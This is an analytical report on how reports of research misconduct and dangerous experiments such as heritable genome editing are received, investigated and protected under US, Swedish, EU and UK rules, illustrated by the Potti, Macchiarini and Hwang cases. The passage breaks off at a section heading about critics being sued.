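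Registration requirements have little influence on a company that sells a genome-editing procedure, because it can raise money from investors instead of public grants and doesn't need to publish in a journal. The company might still register its laboratory work voluntarily to look responsible. That would be useful, because if it later departed from the entry, an employee would have something specific to report. But the company could leave out whatever it regarded as a trade secret.

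A company can move the risky step to another country. WHO's governance framework includes an invented case in which unscrupulous entrepreneurs and clinics expand from assisted reproduction into heritable editing, serving international clients from a country with minimal oversight. In a 2021 interview published as *Kazuto Kato*, committee member Kazuto Kato said that rogue clinics were already planning heritable changes to "improve" people. The same route has since worked for "three-person IVF", a related experimental fertility technique that the United States prohibits. The news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it.

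The WHO committee wanted genome-editing research to take place only in countries with relevant rules and oversight. If a company did such research at a clinic in a foreign country without them, the proposed channel could receive a complaint but might have nobody in that country to send it to. WHO could try sending it to the company's home country or the authority that licensed its doctors, but either could act only if its rules covered work abroad.

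Patent holders may have more influence over a company than a journal does, but the committee's list of partners for the reporting network does not mention them. The committee heard that the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts with patents on genome-editing tools, does not license them for clinical editing of the human germline. A company that used the tools for this anyway would risk a lawsuit, and a report of its work would give the patent holder reason to investigate. The committee noted that patents apply only in particular countries and usually affect commercial development more than research.

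### Whether WHO should receive reports it cannot investigate

Critics can object that the proposed channel would have no inspectors and no power to close a clinic. If a national government approved of an experiment or didn't care about it, WHO could do little except forward a complaint and protest. Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, welcomed the registry of laboratory research and the approach to whistleblowing as "much needed". In the council's *Nuffield Council welcomes new international guidance on governance of human genome editing*, he nevertheless questioned whether any mechanism would be enough to make heritable editing ethical and fair.

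The committee replied that protest sometimes works. It credits the Director-General's July 2019 statement with influencing Russia's refusal to approve Denis Rebrikov's plans. Russian officials may well have refused anyway, but the example shows that WHO can be useful when a government is able and willing to stop a project. China was probably in that position in 2018, judging by how quickly it ordered He's team to stop once the news was public. A forwarding service may be enough in such cases.

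Some reports would be mistaken, and others malicious, because rival companies and laboratories compete for money and credit. Even a false accusation of illegal embryo editing could ruin a scientist. The academies' commission proposed keeping complaints private until the authorities had investigated them. This would protect innocent people, but it would also let a government keep a complaint secret by never finishing the investigation. The commission wanted concerns to be made public eventually but set no deadline. WHO could reduce this risk by publishing, without names, how many complaints it had sent to each country and how many had gone unanswered after six months.

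Money is the more immediate obstacle. The committee warned against giving WHO "unfunded mandates". It had considered several models for a permanent international body, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and concluded that each would need considerably more money than was then spent worldwide on the international governance of genome editing. It also expected the COVID-19 pandemic to limit the attention and resources available.

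A few experts could check a registry of about 126 trials in their spare time, and WHO could publish an address for concerns and have one or two people answer them for a small part of its budget. Investigations and whistleblower protection would be much more expensive, and they depend mainly on national governments. WHO could therefore open the address before the rest of the network existed, as long as it told people clearly that it could forward their concerns but could not protect their jobs.

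## How a report about a researcher is received and investigated

WHO's proposed channel would mostly forward concerns to other bodies, so its value depends on what the next recipient does. In the United States, that recipient is often the accused researcher's own employer. A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, requires any institution that applies for or receives Public Health Service money to look into allegations of research misconduct against its own staff. The revised version covers allegations received since 1 January 2026. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the results but leaves most of the investigating to the institution.

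### From allegation to federal finding

HHS defines an allegation as a disclosure of possible research misconduct, by any means of communication, made directly to an institutional or HHS official. It can be a formal letter or a remark in a corridor, and the person making it does not have to use the word "misconduct".

The institution's research integrity officer, or another designated official, first assesses the allegation using readily available information. The institution must open an inquiry if the allegation describes fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, involves work with a link to Public Health Service support, and is credible and specific enough for someone to look for evidence. Otherwise the official can close the matter but must keep a record of the reasons in case the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) asks for it. Misconduct more than six years old usually falls outside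 the rule, unless the researcher has since reused the suspect work or the misconduct could seriously affect public health or safety.

Whenever possible, the institution must take custody of notebooks, data files and other evidence before or when it tells the researcher about the allegation. If the researcher intentionally destroys relevant records after that, the destruction is further evidence of misconduct.

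The inquiry establishes only whether the allegation may have substance, and it cannot result in a finding of misconduct. If the allegation may have substance, the institution begins an investigation. It must examine all relevant records and interview the accused, the complainant and anyone else available who has relevant information. The institution has to prove that the charge is more likely true than not.

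| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Research integrity officer or another official | Whether the allegation falls under the rule and is specific enough to check | "Promptly", with no set number of days |
| Inquiry | An official or a committee | Whether the allegation may have substance | 90 days |
| Investigation | Usually a committee | Whether to recommend a finding of misconduct | Starts within 30 days and ends within 180 more |
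| Institutional decision | A deciding official, who cannot also be the integrity officer | Whether there was misconduct, and what the institution will do | Within the same 180 days |
| Federal review | ORI | Whether to make a federal finding, settle or close the case | None |
| Federal appeal | An administrative law judge, then the Assistant Secretary for Health | Whether ORI's finding is reasonable and free of material error | 30 days to file; a ruling is due 60 days after the last submission |

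The institution can therefore take 300 days after opening an inquiry to send ORI its decision. It can exceed the 90-day limit for the inquiry if it records why, and ORI can extend the 180-day limit for the investigation. The previous version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), allowed 120 days for the investigation. Universities had asked for more flexibility, and complicated cases do take time, but the longer limits make the procedure even less suitable for stopping an experiment. Matthew Porteus learned of He Jiankui's plan one to three months before the successful embryo transfer, so an inquiry that took the full 90 days might well have ended after the transfer.

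The rule requires an institution to tell ORI immediately if it has reason to believe that public health or safety is at risk, that human subjects need immediate protection, or that research should stop. ORI can then alert funders and other agencies without waiting for proof of misconduct.

### Where a report of unapproved human research goes

Suppose a nurse tells the integrity officer that a professor is giving patients experimental treatments without approval. This is not research misconduct under the federal definition, so the officer would probably have to close the case at the assessment stage. Under the eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, ORI "may refer" an allegation outside its remit to a more suitable body, but is not required to.

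The nurse could go to the university's ethics committee, the federal Office for Human Research Protections or the FDA. If the committee never approved the study, it has no approval to suspend, but it can alert university officials, who can order the professor to stop. Federal rules on human subjects require institutions to have written procedures for promptly reporting serious or continuing violations to the Office for Human Research Protections. That office can restrict an institution's permission to do federally funded research on people, but it may have no authority over a privately funded study.

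The FDA has authority over trials of drugs, biological products and devices regardless of who pays for them. It can inspect trial sites, put trials on hold and disqualify investigators from testing new products. The FDA would be the best place to report a privately funded attempt at heritable editing in the United States.

Some reports may belong with both the integrity officer and the ethics committee, such as one about a forged approval letter that hides an experiment. The misconduct rule lets the officer share the case with the committee, so the nurse should not have to work out which one has jurisdiction. But an officer who sees only that the complaint doesn't meet the federal definition of misconduct could close it without telling anyone.

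### How many allegations lead to findings

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) received 713 allegations in 2024 (*Annual Report CY 2024*, 2025) and 446 in 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The table combines these reports with the breakdown of 2024 closures in a legal blog post by Martin and Merrill (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
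| Closed without a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Closed after an investigation that found no misconduct | 31 | 43 |
| Institution found misconduct, but ORI declined to pursue it | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

Many of the cases ORI closed in 2025 began in earlier years. In 82 of the 127 cases it closed after an investigation, the institution itself had found misconduct, but ORI declined to pursue them because it thought a separate federal finding was unwarranted or the institution had already done enough. The ratio of that year's two findings to the 446 allegations therefore doesn't show that almost all the complaints were baseless.

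The annual figures are also hard to compare. ORI started 2024 with 38 cases, opened 117 and closed 119, which should have left 36, but its next report shows 231 cases continuing from previous years. The office probably changed what it counts as a case, so the rise in cases opened may not mean much. It also says it opens a case when an institution sends a completed investigation report, so the table doesn't show how many investigations universities began.

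The fall in federal findings is clearer. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* described those two cases as the lowest total since at least 2006, down from the usual ten or so a year. The office had staff cuts and leadership changes that year, and an archived page from March listed only two dozen staff. It handled more than 6,000 institutional assurance records in 2025, so it could not have investigated everybody itself even with a full staff.

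### The Potti case at Duke

A university that investigates a successful scientist may have to return grants, retract papers and answer to patients. It also chooses who assesses the complaint. Even a detailed report can fail to start the formal procedure, as happened at Duke University with a report about Anil Potti, a cancer researcher.

Potti's group claimed it could use the activity of genes in a tumour to predict which chemotherapy would work. In November 2007 three biostatisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they could not reproduce the results. Bradford Perez, a third-year medical student in Potti's laboratory, could examine how the group built its predictors. In late March or early April 2008 he wrote a three-page memo, which became public nearly seven years later.

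Perez (2015), in *The Med Student’s Memo*, described two serious problems with how Potti's group tested its predictors. Researchers commonly check a predictor by cross-validation, building it from some of their samples and testing it on the others. Potti's group had removed samples that did not fit, which inflates the measured accuracy. For a predictor of sensitivity to radiation, it had started with 59 cell lines and discarded more than half. The group had also used all the samples to choose the most promising genes before it ran the test. Perez wrote that this could produce accuracy above 90% even from random samples.

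He also found that different versions of the group's software gave drastically different results. He wanted all further analysis to stop until independent people had tested the predictors blind, using data they had not obtained through Potti's group. He had already given up authorship of at least four papers.

Perez took his concerns to Joseph Nevins, Potti's senior collaborator. According to emails in The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab* (2015), Perez understood from Nevins that the problem was somewhere on a range from sloppy work or a difference of opinion to research fraud. Nevins asked him not to write to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which was funding his research year, because that would in effect start an internal investigation. Nevins acknowledged a serious conflict of interest but wanted to handle the matter himself.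 Perez agreed, and on 1 April he told a Duke adviser that he did not think a formal investigation was necessary yet.

By 10 April, the dean of the medical school and two vice deans knew of the concerns. On 16 April, Nevins and Potti promised to recheck every dataset they had posted. On 22 April, the interim vice dean for medical education wrote to the Hughes institute that there had been "no allegations of scientific misconduct", as The Cancer Letter reported. In October, administrators met again to discuss Potti, apparently because of the memo, according to *duke scandal timeline*.

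Meanwhile, Duke was using the predictors to choose chemotherapy for patients in three clinical trials, which had begun in 2007 and 2008 and eventually enrolled 117 people. Duke paused enrolment in autumn 2009 after further outside criticism, then resumed it after a review. The BMJ reported that Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010 and ended them a few months later, and that Potti resigned that November. The final suspension followed an article in The Cancer Letter revealing that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes Scholar, which was much easier for a reporter to check than his statistics.

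The federal government issued findings of misconduct in 2015, more than seven years after the memo. NIH's *Findings of Research Misconduct* lists papers on several of the predictors, including those for the drug cisplatin and for breast cancer relapse.

Duke's officials have a partial defence. Perez did not accuse anyone of fraud in the memo, he accepted an informal review, and scientists often disagree honestly about statistics. Duke later said that it had supported Perez and would have handled many things differently with more complete information. But Perez had described the removal of data to make results look better, which can be falsification, and had proposed an independent test that would have been cheap compared with a clinical trial. Statisticians told The Cancer Letter that a thorough, unbiased review in April 2008, when the trials were just getting started, would have found evidence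 of fraud.

Even the revised rule might not have helped. Like the old rule, it requires institutions to keep people with unresolved conflicts of interest out of misconduct proceedings, but this requirement applies only after an official treats a complaint as an allegation. If officials call the complaint a difference of opinion, ORI may never hear of it. Perez could have written to ORI himself. The regulation allows ORI to respond directly to any allegation, though ORI refers those that warrant an inquiry to the institution or another part of the department.

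### Sweden's national board

In Sweden, a national board rather than the university decides whether a researcher committed misconduct. Since January 2020, universities have had to send the board all suspected fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Its chair is a judge, and its other members are mostly researchers. The researcher can appeal the board's decision to an administrative court. The university still handles lesser breaches and decides what happens to the researcher's job. The reform came after the Karolinska Institute cleared the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini of misconduct in 2015 and then found him guilty in 2018.

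A board like this has no grants to lose when it finds against a famous professor. Its members also see cases from the whole country, so they gain experience that a small university lacks. An American university can, at least in principle, act faster, because its officials can seize a notebook or close a laboratory the same day. A system could combine these advantages by having the university secure the evidence and the board judge it.

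Under Sweden's system, Perez's complaint might still not have been investigated. A university has to recognize a suspicion of misconduct before it can refer it to the board, and Duke's deans told the Hughes institute that nobody had alleged any misconduct. A student who could write directly to an outside board could have bypassed the deans. Like ORI, though, the Swedish board handles only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and reports of unapproved experiments on patients go to the authorities that enforce the ethics-review law.

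### Anonymous channels that allow replies

A two-way channel lets an official question someone who reports anonymously. The person gets a random code when they submit a report, and can use it later to read and answer questions without giving a name or email address. Suppose a report says only that the data in a paper on kidneys are wrong, which might not be specific enough to justify an inquiry. The official might ask which figure is wrong and where the original files are. The answers could make the complaint specific enough that the institution has to pursue it.

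The officer can also use the channel to tell the complainant what happened. Under the federal rule, institutions don't have to tell a complainant whether an inquiry led to an investigation, and many witnesses already suspect that nothing will happen. Even a message that the university has secured the files would help.

Anonymity is harder to maintain once an investigation starts. The institution must give the accused a transcript of each witness's interview, and in a laboratory of five people the details may reveal who made the report. A person who never gives a name avoids the interview, but the case then depends on documents, which may be enough to show that an image was manipulated but are unlikely to show that a professor verbally told a student to delete results.

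Holland & Knight's *ORI Issues New Confidentiality Guidance Under The Revised Research Misconduct Regulations* notes that the revised rule protects the identities of witnesses as well as those of the accused and the complainant. However, the institution decides who needs to know these identities, so the rule offers little reassurance to someone who doesn't trust the institution.

### Holding a report until a second person comes forward

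Information escrow is designed for witnesses who would report someone if they knew others would too. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that people give sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only if conditions set in advance are met. In their example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint with instructions to send it to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same individual. They also suggest using escrows for corporate and public whistleblowing.

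For example, a postdoctoral researcher might deposit a report with the escrow agent in January saying that her professor is inventing data. The agent tells nobody until September, when a technician who knows nothing about her report names the same professor. The agent then sends both reports to the university. Neither witness has to accuse the professor alone, and the university gets two accounts that support each other. But the professor has had eight more months to continue. If the postdoctoral researcher had reported openly in January, a 90-day inquiry could have finished by the spring.

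Whether escrow produces more reports depends on how many people know about the misconduct. As an invented example, suppose witnesses decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of reporting openly but a 50% chance of making a deposit, because a deposit feels safer.

| People who know | Chance of at least one open report | Chance of at least two deposits, so that the agent forwards them |
|---|---|---|
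| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 25% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 81% |

With one or two witnesses, escrow does worse even though each person is much more willing to use it. With three it makes almost no difference, and with five it is clearly better. Escrow also changes the volunteer's dilemma, in which each witness hopes that somebody else will report. A first deposit achieves nothing without a second, so the chance that another witness will come forward becomes a reason to deposit.

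Escrow suits a case like He Jiankui's, because he had many confidants and they were mostly separate from one another. Deposits from Stephen Quake and Matthew Porteus would have matched before the successful embryo transfer, although Quake might not have made one because he believed a hospital had approved the study. By contrast, if Perez was the only insider willing to object, an escrow agent would have held his memo while patients joined the trials.

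The agent should forward a single report immediately if it describes danger to a person, and let other depositors set a date after which their report is forwarded on its own. Otherwise a lone witness might feel they had done their duty when nobody in authority knew about the problem. The agent should also be independent of the university, and would need to verify identities so that one person could not make two deposits.

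### False reports and the rights of the accused

Most of these reforms make reporting easier, which will bring in some false reports. Under the federal rule, a complainant acts in good faith if they reasonably believe the allegation, given what they know at the time, even if it turns out to be wrong. Someone who knows of facts that disprove the allegation, or recklessly ignores them, is not acting in good faith and loses the rule's protection against retaliation. ORI's annual figures do not show how many complaints are malicious. The 43 cases that ended in 2025 with no finding after a full investigation may include mistaken complaints, malicious ones and true ones that nobody could prove.

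An innocent researcher can still spend most of a year under suspicion. The rule gives the accused written notice of the allegations, access to the evidence, a chance to comment on the inquiry report and 30 days to respond to the draft investigation report. The accused can also name witnesses for the institution to interview. The institution must consider credible evidence of honest error. During the proceedings it must, as far as possible, disclose the accused's identity only to people who need to know it.

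If the institution finds no misconduct, it must make reasonable efforts, on request, to restore the person's reputation. ORI left this duty out of its draft rule but put it back after public objections. It also dropped a plan to publish notices of institutional investigations that had not led to a federal finding. Dropping the plan spares people publicity over charges that ORI did not adopt, but it may also keep future employers from hearing about many of the 82 cases in which an institution found misconduct.

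The revision leaves the accused worse off in one respect. Previously, a researcher who contested a federal finding could have a judge consider the evidence afresh at a hearing. Now the judge reviews the existing record, and the researcher cannot add to it or demand documents from ORI. The finding has no effect during the appeal. This process is quicker, but it relies heavily on the institution's file, and a university that wanted to protect a senior researcher by blaming a junior one could compile a poor file. Independent investigators would help the accused in that case as much as they would have helped Perez.

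## Retaliation against research whistleblowers and the protections offered to them

Whistleblowers can lose their jobs or reputations for reporting a colleague, even when they are right. It is hard to establish how often this happens because the main survey of research whistleblowers is more than thirty years old.

### How often reporting is punished

In 1993 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) commissioned a survey of people who had reported misconduct in cases that had since closed. The Research Triangle Institute's *Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases* (1995) presents the results for 68 whistleblowers. According to the *ORI Annual Report 1995* (1996), 69% of them suffered at least one harm as a result of their report, and 25% suffered a serious one, such as losing a position or failing to get tenure, a promotion or a pay rise. Others described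 cuts to their research or travel money, counter-accusations, slow reviews of their manuscripts and grant applications, and colleagues who shunned them. The sample is so small that, even if it had been random, the true share of whistleblowers harmed could easily have been anywhere from 58% to 80%.

The same whistleblowers were less negative about the long-term effects. About 62% thought reporting had a neutral effect on their careers, professional activities and personal lives, while 28% saw a negative effect and 10% a mixed one. When asked whether they would report again, 68% said yes and 12% said probably. More than half of those who had suffered severe consequences would still report.

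More worryingly, whistleblowers suffered whether or not the institution upheld their allegations, and they blamed institutional officials for the most serious harm more often than they blamed the accused or their colleagues.

The Research Triangle Institute also surveyed scientists whom institutions had investigated and cleared. *The fallout* (Lubalin and Matheson, 1999) compared them with whistleblowers. While a case was under way, whistleblowers reported more, and more severe, negative outcomes than the accused did. Afterwards, the exonerated scientists seemed to fare worse in several personal respects, including mental and physical health. Lubalin and Matheson advised warning both groups that they were likely to suffer if the case became notorious or they hired a lawyer. The link with hiring a lawyer may be partly because people do so when a case is already going badly.

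Newer figures vary widely. *Whistleblowing in Science* cites a 2010 survey in which 40% of whistleblowers reported no negative impact, and other studies in which between 15% and 43% had felt pressure to drop their allegations. The 2017 survey of eight European universities found much less harm, but it also asked about minor disputes. Respondents told Horbach and colleagues of negative consequences in one of 49 authorship disputes and three of 13 fabrication cases. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but an accusation of fraud plausibly provokes a stronger reaction than a complaint about authorship.

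Surveys of US government employees are larger but cover a different kind of workplace. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that, in a 1980 survey, 55% of those identified as the source of a report believed nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11% said their managers had given them credit. In 2010, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, about a third of those who thought they had been identified perceived threats, reprisals or both.

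### Why the surveys cannot give the risk

A postdoctoral researcher can't use these figures to predict what will happen if she reports her professor, because they cover only people who decided to report, and those with the most to fear are the most likely to have kept quiet. Suppose half of all witnesses have secure jobs and a 20% risk of retaliation, while the other half have insecure jobs and an 80% risk. If 60% of the secure witnesses and only 10% of the insecure ones report, a survey of whistleblowers will find that 29% suffered retaliation. If everyone reported, the figure would be 50%.

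The figures could also be too high because angry people may be more willing to answer a questionnaire, or too low because whistleblowers who have left science, including some of the worst cases, are harder to find. Respondents may also misjudge why something happened to them. A scientist who loses a grant after reporting a colleague may blame the report when the application was weak, while another may not recognize retaliation that an employer has disguised as a budget decision.

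The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) wanted to survey whistleblowers again around 2010 but could not. *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases* (Greene, Bonito and colleagues, 2011) explains that ORI by then interpreted its confidentiality rules so strictly that it could not give the researchers any names. The researchers tried several other ways to find whistleblowers, but all failed. ORI's *Supporting Statement for the Whistleblower Study* acknowledges that the ideal study would have involved talking to former complainants.

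Greene and colleagues interviewed 102 research integrity officers. Among the officers' most recent formal complainants, 71% held senior posts, at the level of professor or scientist. Eleven officers had met only people who were considering a complaint, and six of these officers described someone junior. Only 58% of the officers usually discussed possible adverse consequences at a first meeting, and 14% said their institution assigned complainants an adviser. An officer who doesn't discuss the consequences may encourage more reports, but also leaves people unprepared for them.

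In *A pilot study of universities' willingness to solicit whistleblowers*, Byrn, Redman and Merz asked officials at 25 large American research universities whether they would forward a letter to people who had complained about research, and 41% of the officials responded. They noted that the only interview study of whistleblowers in academic research was more than two decades old.

### The Karolinska doctors

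Paolo Macchiarini was a surgeon who implanted plastic windpipes seeded with patients' own stem cells. In December 2010 he became a visiting professor at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, and he operated on three patients at the neighbouring university hospital, all of whom eventually died. The last operation, in August 2012, left a woman in intensive care for more than three years. According to the whistleblowers' own legal filing, published by the Swedish public-interest law firm Centrum för rättvisa (2024), her doctor, Thomas Fux, asked his colleagues Matthias Corbascio, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson for help in 2013.

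The doctors compared patients' records with Macchiarini's papers and concluded that the papers made the results look far better than they were. They sent the Karolinska Institute two complaints in 2014. They also objected that he had performed experimental operations on people without permission from the regional ethics board or the Swedish Medical Products Agency.

That November a New York Times article made the allegations public, and the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, promised an external inquiry. Retraction Watch's *How the Karolinska protected Paolo Macchiarini* relays Simonson's account that the doctors were then accused of violating patients' privacy and threatened with immediate dismissal. They kept their jobs, but in December they learned that the head of their clinic would give them a formal warning, the last step before dismissal. The institute also reported them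 to the police, who questioned Corbascio.

Hospitals have good reason to keep patient records confidential and not let staff browse them freely. But these records were the only evidence that could expose the papers, and doctors who had treated the patients were among the few people able to read them. An employer that punishes whistleblowers for how they gathered evidence can claim that it is not punishing them for reporting.

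The outside investigator, Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery, concluded in May 2015 that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. His report names all four complainants, so they were no longer anonymous (Gerdin, 2015). In August, Karolinska Institutet cleared Macchiarini anyway. Hamsten explained that Gerdin had lacked important data on two of the patients and that comments from Macchiarini and his co-authors had strongly influenced the outcome (Karolinska Institutet, 2015). The institute reopened the matter only after a Swedish television documentary aired in January 2016. Hamsten resigned, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini. In 2023, a Swedish appeals court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three patients.

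The doctors were only partly vindicated. In June 2018 the institute found seven authors of six papers guilty of misconduct. The BMJ reported that they included Macchiarini and Grinnemo, one of the whistleblowers. The institute judged another 31 authors "blameworthy" but not guilty. Its president, Ole Petter Ottersen, said that the whistleblowers deserved praise but that reporting was no defence. Karolinska Institutet (2018) nevertheless discussed Grinnemo's position under a separate heading, "Whistle blower found responsible for misconduct".

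Ottersen had a point, since otherwise a guilty author could escape punishment by being the first to complain. But co-authors often know most about what is wrong with a paper, and the decision gave them a reason to stay silent. An institution could still record a co-author's responsibility but reduce the penalty if they came forward before anyone else found the problem.

### Ryu Young-joon and the television programme

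Ryu Young-joon had been a key member of Hwang Woo-suk's laboratory at Seoul National University. Hwang became a national hero in South Korea by claiming to have cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them. After leaving the group, Ryu came to doubt the results. He has said he also feared Hwang would test the cells on a ten-year-old boy with a spinal injury. In 2005 he contacted "PD Notebook", an investigative programme on the broadcaster MBC.

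By going to television, the whistleblower avoided a university that had strong reason to protect its most famous scientist, but he still faced a hostile public. After the first broadcast, about how Hwang's team had obtained human eggs, viewers complained to the programme's advertisers and it lost 11 of its 12 advertisements, according to Daum's *In 2005, science world's biggest scandal unravels in Seoul*. MBC then had to apologize because its reporters had pressured members of Hwang's team into talking. A second programme questioned the research itself. Young scientists found duplicated photographs in one of Hwang's papers, and on 10 January 2006 the university announced that he had no cloned stem cells.

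By then Ryu had lost his hospital post. In the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*, the programme's executive producer said that Ryu's identity had leaked and that his bosses could not stand the pressure. The head of the hospital said that Ryu had to resign because he had stopped coming to work. Both accounts could be true, since Ryu and his family went into hiding for six months, as Pesquisa FAPESP reports.

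He did not speak publicly about his role for eight years. When he did, in a blog post and an interview with *Nature* excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he received both support and abuse. By 2023 he was a professor of pathology at another university hospital. *Pathologist gears up for another fight against disgraced scientist Hwang Woo-seok* (Kang, 2023) reports that he had no telephone in his office because Hwang's followers kept calling.

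The Karolinska doctors' trouble came mainly from their institution, which the law can require to stop. Much of Ryu's trouble came from strangers, whom employment law does not cover, so keeping his name secret would have protected him better than any right to compensation.

### Five laws and what they cover

No single law protects everyone who reports a dangerous or dishonest researcher. The table compares three American rules with the main European and British ones.

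| Law | Who is protected | Which reports, and to whom | Proof and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 CFR Part 93 (US) | Anyone who makes a good-faith allegation, plus witnesses and committee members | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in work linked to Public Health Service money, reported to the institution or HHS | The institution must take reasonable and practical steps to protect the person, who has no right to sue under the rule |
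| False Claims Act (US) | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud on the federal government, reported internally or in a lawsuit | The person must show that the employer acted because of the report; reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees |
| 41 USC 4712 (US) | Employees of organizations with federal grants or contracts | Waste, law-breaking under a grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, reported to an inspector general or another listed recipient | The person must show that the report contributed to the harm; the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway; reinstatement and damages |
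| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers in a broad sense, including the self-employed, volunteers, trainees and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, reported internally, to an authority or sometimes publicly | The employer must prove another reason for its action; remedies under national law, including full compensation |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Workers, and a few students such as trainee nurses | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or danger to anyone's health or safety, usually reported to the employer or a listed regulator | The employer must show why it mistreated the worker; compensation without a fixed limit |

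Of these protections, 42 CFR Part 93 covers the widest range of people but is the weakest. It defines retaliation as an adverse action by the institution or one of its members, so that institution is the only one that promises to protect an outsider, and it may not be their employer. If a university breaks the promise, ORI can take action against the university, but this does not give a whistleblower their job back.

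In 1993 Congress ordered HHS to write stronger regulations on retaliation. HHS proposed some in 2000 but never finished them. ORI's 1995 interim guidelines suggested that a university settle a retaliation complaint within 180 days, either by appointing a panel of at least three people without conflicts of interest or by agreeing to binding arbitration. If the university substantially followed the guidelines, ORI would not review whether its decision was right. The university was therefore judging complaints about its own officials, whom whistleblowers blamed for the worst harm.

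In 2017 a government watchdog found that "fear of reprisal" was deterring people from reporting unethical experiments on patients, according to Relias Media's *HHS to Take Action to Protect Research Whistleblowers*. The Office for Human Research Protections, which is responsible for patients' safety, agreed to tell complainants that they might gain legal protection by also sending their allegations to a body such as the HHS inspector general. A nurse who reported only to the office could have been left without that protection.

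The EU directive, adopted in 2019, makes it easier to prove retaliation. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation for the report. The worker needs only to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was true. Workers can normally go to the press only if the authorities have failed to act in time, but they can go directly if there is an imminent danger to the public or if the authorities are likely to conceal the matter. The directive also limits an employer's ability to sue over how the worker obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. If the directive had been in force in 2014, it would have helped the Karolinska doctors in the dispute over patients' records, provided that their complaint concerned a field the directive covers.

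The EU whistleblower directive lists public health, including the safety of medicines, among the areas it covers, but not research misconduct. A scientist who reports invented data in a psychology paper may therefore have no protection under the directive unless EU money is involved. Governments can go further when they turn the directive into national law. Sweden's version also covers other wrongdoing at work that the public has an interest in knowing about.

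British law has the most useful wording for dangerous research, because it protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is at risk, whether or not the activity is illegal. It also applies when the danger is in another country. If a British postdoctoral researcher had reported He Jiankui's plan, the law could have protected her from mistreatment by her own university.

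### The False Claims Act and its rewards

The False Claims Act is the only one of the five laws that pays people to report. Anyone who knows that an organization has obtained federal money by fraud can sue on the government's behalf. The court keeps the complaint secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. To win, the government or the whistleblower must prove it more likely than not that the organization made a false claim that mattered to the payment and either knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The organization can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not.

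Joseph Thomas, a former research analyst at Duke University, sued Duke in 2013, alleging that a technician in a lung laboratory had faked data used in dozens of grant applications and reports. Duke settled in 2019 for $112.5 million, of which Thomas received 30%, or $33.75 million. The case was separate from Anil Potti's, but Duke's handling of Potti is unlikely to have encouraged employees to rely on internal complaints.

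In January 2024, Sholto David, a biologist from Wales who had never worked at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, wrote publicly about duplicated and altered images in the institute's papers. According to Whistleblower LLC, a law firm's website, he had also contacted the institute's integrity office, the papers' authors and the journals. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) reports that he sued the institute that April.

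The case was settled on 16 December 2025. The Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* confirms that David received $2.625 million, or 17.5% of the settlement. Dana-Farber admitted that researchers using six federal grants had produced 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that a supervisor had not overseen them properly. Another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed a flawed paper without disclosing its problems. The settlement did not determine legal liability.

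### Who falls through the gaps

Outside collaborators have the least protection. Most of these laws address retaliation by an employer, but a collaborator is more likely to suffer when the accused scientist ends a project, withholds data or writes a hostile review. Matthew Porteus, for example, was a Stanford professor with no job in Shenzhen. If reporting He Jiankui had ended a friendship or a collaboration with Chinese colleagues, no American whistleblower law would have compensated Porteus. The False Claims Act would not have applied either, unless federal money had paid for part of the work.

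Foreign researchers may have the same legal rights as their colleagues but be unable to use them. A scientist in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A court order for reinstatement two years later would come too late for a scientist who had already left the country.

A doctoral student's protection can depend on how the university pays them. A research assistant may count as an employee even if a scholarship holder in the same laboratory does not. The EU directive covers unpaid trainees, which helps some students, and ORI's rule covers students who report misconduct. But students often most fear a lukewarm reference or a supervisor who loses interest, and both leave little evidence for a court.

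ORI's rule does not cover research that is dangerous but lawful, and the EU directive mostly does not either. Section 4712 and British law cover some dangers even when no law is broken, but under Section 4712 the danger must be "substantial and specific". Someone who thought a planned experiment might harm future generations would struggle to meet that standard while the plan was still vague, which is when a warning would be most useful.

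Confidentiality agreements make people less likely to use their rights. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted in March 2026 that potential whistleblowers may not understand that federal laws protect disclosures to the authorities despite such an agreement.

### When the accused sues the critic

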